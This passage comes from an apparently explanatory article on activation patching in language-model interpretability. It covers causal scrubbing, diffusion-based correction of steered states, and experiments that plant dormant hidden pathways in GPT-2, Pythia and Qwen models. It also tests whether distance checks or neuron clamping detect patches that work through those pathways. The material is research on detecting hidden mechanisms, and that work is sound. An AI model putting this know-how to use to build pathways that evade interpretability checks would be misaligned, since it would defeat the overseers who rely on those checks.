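| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
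| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | 1.5 |

The projection keeps h₂ at 0, so no patch can affect the output through this dormant unit. But patching h₁ now has the same effect as patching h₃, although the network's output does not depend on h₁. The projection restores the equality of h₁ and h₃ by changing both, and the change in h₃ affects the output. Projection is therefore better suited to producing natural-looking states than to finding which part of a state affects the output.

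Grant and colleagues also use the local projection to test whether a patch is harmless, for claims where only changes in output matter. They add the difference between the patched and projected states to natural states and check whether the output changes. The patch of h₁ would fail this test, even though it had no effect when originally applied. Its difference from the projected state is (1, 0, −1), which lowers the output by 1 when added to any natural state.

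The implied set E is either the hull or the collection of flat regions that PCA fits to groups of neighbouring states. The two can differ a great deal if the natural states lie on a curved surface. The hull of a ring includes its empty centre, while a local approximation follows the ring more closely. This difference seems to matter in practice. Slides from *CD3 Hack Friday* (2026) summarise an experiment in which Wurgaft and colleagues changed a concept's value by moving a state either in a straight line or along the curved surface of natural states. When the state moved along the surface, the model's output passed smoothly through neighbouring values. When it moved in a straight line, it passed through the interior, and the output jumped between values that are not neighbours. Projection onto the hull would not have corrected this, because every point on a line between two natural states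 is already in the hull.

### Resampling from real runs

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents causal scrubbing as a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. The method takes its replacement values from real runs. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be exchanged for those from other inputs without affecting the behaviour (Redwood Research, *Causal Scrubbing*). The experimenter makes these exchanges and checks whether the behaviour persists.

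For example, the hypothesis that only h₃ matters in the three-unit network implies that h₁ and h₂ can be taken from a run on any input without changing the output. If the input is 1 and we take h₁ and h₂ from a run on the input 7, the activations are (7, 0, 1). The output is still 1, as the hypothesis predicts.

Each value in this state comes from a real run, but no input produces the combination. Causal scrubbing guarantees only that each resampled part is natural on its own. This explains why Liu and Chen describe it as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately create divergent states.

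The set of allowable settings, E, therefore depends on the hypothesis. It contains all the combinations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis lets every unit vary independently, E is the product I₁ × … × I_d from the theorem. This makes the choice of E unusually explicit, because stating a hypothesis also specifies which settings the test may use.

But the hypothesis that only the rotated coordinate V matters passes the same test, because taking P and Q from other runs also leaves the output unchanged. Resampling from real runs never moves a dormant coordinate, but it doesn't show which description of the network has the right coordinates.

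### Generative models of activations

Luo and colleagues trained a second network to learn the distribution of natural states, without specifying its shape in advance. They collected one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text. They then trained a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, to recover the original activations from versions mixed with random noise.

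One method corrects a steered state by rescaling it to a standard range, mixing it in equal parts with noise, and using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides some of the state's details, and the model fills them in with values typical of natural activations. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the intended change.

They tested this on 500 SAE directions in the eight-billion-parameter model and on vectors for three personality traits in its instruction-tuned version. In both cases, a language model judge rated text from the corrected states as more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. Larger diffusion models did better. Each 60-fold increase in computing power halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum, and steering improved as computing power grew.

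The learned distribution only approximates the natural one. For the smaller Llama model, the Fréchet distance between generated and natural states was 0.53, much lower than the 1.99 for SAE reconstructions but more than twice the 0.22 between natural samples. For the larger model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 between natural samples. The correction also alters states that are already natural. When Luo and colleagues applied it to ordinary activations, the larger model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions.

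The implied E contains the states to which the diffusion model assigns a high enough probability, and the modeler still has to choose the threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might identify unusual activations, so normality could be a matter of degree instead of having a strict boundary. What counts as normal would depend on the web text used for training. In the instruction-tuned model, for example, correcting natural activations raised the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.05.

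A more serious limitation for patching is that the diffusion model assesses one token's state at a time, in one layer. Suppose an experimenter copies the complete last-token state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. Each token's state is natural, so E allows this common experiment, which exact reachability would exclude. But E does not check whether the states from the two prompts can occur together. Liu and Chen raise a related objection, that this method and other distance measures assess the state only where the experimenter changed it, while a dormant pathway may become active further downstream.

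## Experiments with pathways planted in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches work through a dormant pathway, so nobody can check whether a measure of distance from natural states identifies them. In September 2026, Liu and Chen got around this by adding dormant pathways to trained models. They could then switch the pathways off and see which patches stopped working.

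### How the planted pathways work

The experiments used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, a model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The base and source prompts differ only in the number or gender of the subject. A patch succeeds if it makes the model rank the source prompt's answer above the base prompt's.

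Each modified model has 24 extra units in a layer after the patched one. A unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the last position of the prompt, u is a direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, by 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch pushes u·x one standard deviation past the threshold, the unit changes the logit difference between the two answers by about 3.

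Half of the directions u are ones along which x varies a great deal, so a patch can activate the unit by exaggerating a normal difference. Along the other half, x hardly varies, as in the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. The units also differ in how they affect the answer, and Liu and Chen group them into four families:

- **Silent.** The new units write directly to the model's output.
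- **Hijack.** The units feed one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed.** The units feed 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range.** The units feed 128 existing neurons, but a limit keeps each neuron within the range it has on benchmark prompts. The signal is ten times stronger to make up for this.

In the first three families, an active pathway pushes at least one unit or neuron outside its natural range. In the in-range family, every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination of values is unnatural.

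Kadu and colleagues point out that an experiment cannot distinguish a proposed mechanism from the same mechanism plus a term that is zero at every state the experiment visits. A planted unit is such a term if one runs only the benchmark prompts. The planted pathways are dormant on those prompts, but the prompts come from a few templates. The threshold is barely above the benchmark maximum of u·x, so other text might exceed it and activate the pathways.

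Liu and Chen label a patch by running it with the pathways on and again with them off. If a successful patch no longer gives the source's answer with the pathways off, they call it a wrong-mechanism success. The broader label "pathway-dominated" covers any patch where the pathways supply more than half of the final logit difference. The patches include whole states, differences of averages multiplied by up to 5, and several kinds of DAS direction. The experiments cover 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including unmodified models and repeat runs.

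### Distances at the patched site

Liu and Chen score each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Two of the methods measure how far a patched state is from natural states at the patched site. One uses the distance to the nearest natural state. The other, from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, uses the distance to a flat region that PCA fits to the 30 nearest natural states. On the gender task, both methods had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family of pathways. On the agreement task, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and between 0.47 and 0.62 in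 the Pythia models.

An AUROC of 0.21 means that the wrong-mechanism success is further from the natural states in only about one pair in five. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to flip the decision through some planted units, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. If so, the low scores are partly due to how they built the units, with thresholds just above the natural maximum and strong effects above those thresholds. A pathway that needed a large change would be easier to detect at the patched site.

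*Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a note for clinicians, treats an AUROC below 0.5 as a sign that the analyst has read the test in the wrong direction, and recommends reversing it. Here, that would mean trusting patches more the further they are from natural states, which would help on the gender task but not for agreement in the Pythia models. It would also make it harder to find pathway-dominated patches among all patches, successful or not. The same two distances have AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84 for finding them, so a larger distance is a warning sign.

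Two other methods did better in some cases. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, scored between 0.60 and 0.82 in GPT-2 but only about 0.3 for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. Grant and colleagues' test for harmless divergence scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

Distances also respond to changes that have no effect. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set a threshold for each distance so that it flagged 90% of the harmful patches. These thresholds also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless movements along disconnected directions.

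Researchers already use checks at the patched site. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. As written, the threshold seems far too low, because typical Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions, a natural state typically has a distance of about √768, or 28, so almost every patch would be flagged and the label would depend only on the size of the effect.

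*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a different check in Gemma 3, comparing patched and steered states with the original ones. Their cosine similarity was above 0.99, and the changed states were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. The paper was concerned that the interventions might simply disrupt the model, and this is reasonable evidence that they did not. But a small change may be enough to activate a dormant pathway. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, a patch along one direction never moves a state further than patching the whole state does, so it can activate such a pathway without being unusually large.

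### Clamping the neurons in later layers

Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. For each MLP neuron in the later layers, they record the range of values at the last position on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every neuron clamped to its range. A neuron that would have gone above the range gets the highest permitted value, and one that would have gone below gets the lowest. If LD is the logit difference after the patch and LD_c is the value with clamping,

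HPC = max(0, s(LD − LD_c)) / m,

where s is the sign of LD and m is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. For example, suppose m is 4 and a patch gives a logit difference of 3 in favour of "she". If clamping changes this to 1 in favour of "he", HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. A patch along a disconnected direction has an HPC of 0, because it does not change the later neurons.

HPC had AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed families in all four models. A version that clamps only neurons almost never active on natural prompts did much worse on the hijack and distributed families, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77, because those pathways use neurons that are normally active.

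These scores are less impressive than they look. Liu and Chen designed the first three families to push single neurons out of range, which is what HPC detects. In the silent family, the planted units count as later neurons and their natural range is just 0, so clamping them is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

The figures are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled all successful patches of GPT-2 on the gender task, HPC's AUROC fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77, compared with 0.60–0.64 for the Mahalanobis distance. Part of this drop comes from the pooling method, which ranks scores separately within each configuration. If most successes in one configuration are wrong-mechanism successes but few in another are, even a perfect method would rank some wrong-mechanism successes in the first below genuine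 successes in the second.

Individual configurations can be unstable too. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware with the same code and random seed, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages for the three larger models changed much less between random seeds, usually by a few hundredths for these families.

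### Ordinary values in an unnatural combination

The in-range family is a better test because the limits on individual neurons are built into the pathway. Clamping usually corrects little here, just as it would not detect a patch that only stops two neurons from cancelling each other out.

Liu and Chen also tried projecting each later layer onto the flat region around its 30 nearest natural activations before clamping, to account for how neurons vary together. The table gives AUROCs among successful patches. "Site distance" is the local PCA distance at the patched site. The figures for the three larger models are averages over three random seeds.

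| Model and task | Site distance, silent | Clamping, silent | Site distance, in-range | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
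| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

In the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on in-range pathways. Projection raised all of these scores, and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B it recovered most of what clamping had missed. But no method was reliably better than chance on the gender task in the same model, where only a few configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. The 0.94 for agreement in GPT-2 is an exception, based on 134 wrong-mechanism successes in two configurations. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

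### How often learned patches find the pathways

DAS can find a planted pathway without being told that it exists. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models and counted how many of its successes were pathway-dominated. For the silent, hijack and distributed families, the shares were:

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
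| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task in GPT-2, these patches succeeded on 87% to 91% of examples. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would probably conclude that DAS had found where the model represents gender. Liu and Chen argue that DAS uses a planted pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. GPT-2 has a strong natural signal for agreement, so DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways there.

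They then made the normal mechanism harder to reach by barring DAS from using the 32 directions along which the site's states vary most, as well as the direction it finds in the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples for the same three families, and all these successes were pathway-dominated. The result was less clear for agreement in the Pythia models. Restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples there, but only 20% to 51% of the successes were pathway-dominated, so the excluded directions evidently did not contain the whole natural signal. Restricted DAS rarely exploited in-range pathways, with success rates of at most 2.2% on the gender task.

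With a penalty on unusual activity in later layers, ordinary DAS could find a direction that used the model's own mechanism, though it succeeded less often. Liu and Chen tested this only in GPT-2. The penalty, which they added to the training objective, was the average distance between later MLP activations and those on natural prompts with the intended answer. On the gender task, success rates fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%.

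The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. On the gender task, the success rate of restricted DAS fell from 66% to 17% for the hijack family, but only from 34.5% to 30% for the distributed family. Between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. If the allowed directions do not include the real mechanism, the optimizer cannot find it and may keep using the planted pathway despite the penalty.

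### Looking for dormant pathways in unmodified models

The experiments with planted pathways test how methods behave when a dormant pathway exists, but they don't measure how often training produces one. Liu and Chen therefore also measured HPC in the original models, including on the name task. They counted successful patches with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplies more than a typical natural logit difference. For whole-state patching, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, the average share of such patches was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and it rounded to zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

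Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B, where some successes had an HPC above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded only the one or four directions with the most variation, together with the direction from ordinary DAS. On the agreement task, these were 49 of 154 successes (32%) with one high-variation direction excluded and 47 of 155 (30%) with four. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1 with one direction excluded, although restricted DAS succeeded much more often there.

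The suspicious patches in Qwen2.5-7B all occurred at the last position in layer 20. They pushed normally active neurons outside their ranges rather than switching on silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because there is no planted label to confirm the mechanism, and clamping may exaggerate the effect if later components react to it. Unlike most of the planted cases, these patches also stood out at the patched site, where their local PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times those of whole-state patches. If they do use a dormant pathway, measuring distance at the patched site might have detected them.

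The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In the modified models, checking for an HPC above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway kept them in range. The check could therefore miss natural pathways that depend on unusual combinations of activations, even if such pathways are common.

HPC also misses pathways that work through attention, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last position. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe how such a pathway could open. An attention head gives each word a score and turns the scores into weights. For a word with a weight of 1%, the score must rise by about log 100, or 4.6, before the head gives it half of its attention. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states at that word, and let g be the gradient of the score. To a first approximation,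 patching the whole state raises the score by g·Δ, while patching along the best single direction raises it by

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖).

If the head does not respond to the difference between the prompts, g·Δ is 0 and patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged. Patching along the best direction can still raise the score by 4.6 if ‖g‖‖Δ‖ is at least 9.2. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, some learned patches had an effect where patching the whole state had no significant one. These patches worked mostly through attention. HPC is not designed to detect this, so the result is compatible with Liu and Chen's low rates.

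As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of the planted-pathway experiments or a reply to them. Tanyel and Ayvaz, whose results are the closest independent evidence, planted no pathways and did not test HPC.

### Allowable settings that include later layers

Liu and Chen do not use Halpern and Pearl's theory, but each of their methods suggests a different set E. A limit on the distance at the patched site corresponds to a set E that restricts only the patched layer. When the AUROC for this distance is below 0.5, the limit tends to exclude a larger share of genuine successes than of wrong-mechanism successes. Making E smaller would not correct this, and on the gender task it would usually remove genuine successes first.

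E covers every endogenous variable, including the neurons in later layers and the model's answer. A modeler could define E using the natural ranges from HPC, with one set for "he" and another for "she". This would work only if E applied to the complete state that results from the patch. As Kadu and colleagues note, the experimenter chooses the values at the patched site, but the network determines the values at later sites, so one has to run the patch and record them.

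This E would allow many more states than a list of exactly reachable ones, because a neuron can take any value in its range. It could still exclude a good patch if the patch pushed some neuron out of its range without affecting the answer. On the gender task in GPT-2, a measure of how unusual the activity in the later layers is, which resembles a test of membership in E, had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69 for the first three families. HPC, which also tests whether the unusual activity affects the answer, had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

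AC2(a) can include that further test. The tester includes in W the neurons that leave their ranges and sets each to the nearest permitted value, as HPC does. If the model still gives the source's answer, the patch changes the answer in an allowable setting, so AC2(a) holds. If the original answer returns, that contingency fails and the tester needs to find another. Unlike the 2015 definition, the 2005 definition allows such contingencies, though the tester then has to check AC2(b) as well.

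No separate limits on each neuron can exclude an in-range pathway. E can, because it can forbid a combination of values while allowing each value in it separately. But E is hard to specify. Even if each of 128 neurons could only be high or low, there would be 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Liu and Chen used at most 6,000 pairs of prompts per task in their main experiments, so allowing only the observed combinations would exclude nearly every patch. Projection onto nearby natural states is one way to fill in the gaps, and its uneven results show that the outcome depends heavily on how they are filled.

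Whether a limit excludes the planted pathways also depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the planted units were variables, a simple limit on their outputs would exclude the pathways in all four families, because each unit outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt. The in-range family is hard to detect only when the model includes the 128 neurons that receive the signal but not the units that send it. Liu and Chen know where those units are because they added them, but a pathway that arises in training may have no single variable that shows when it is active.
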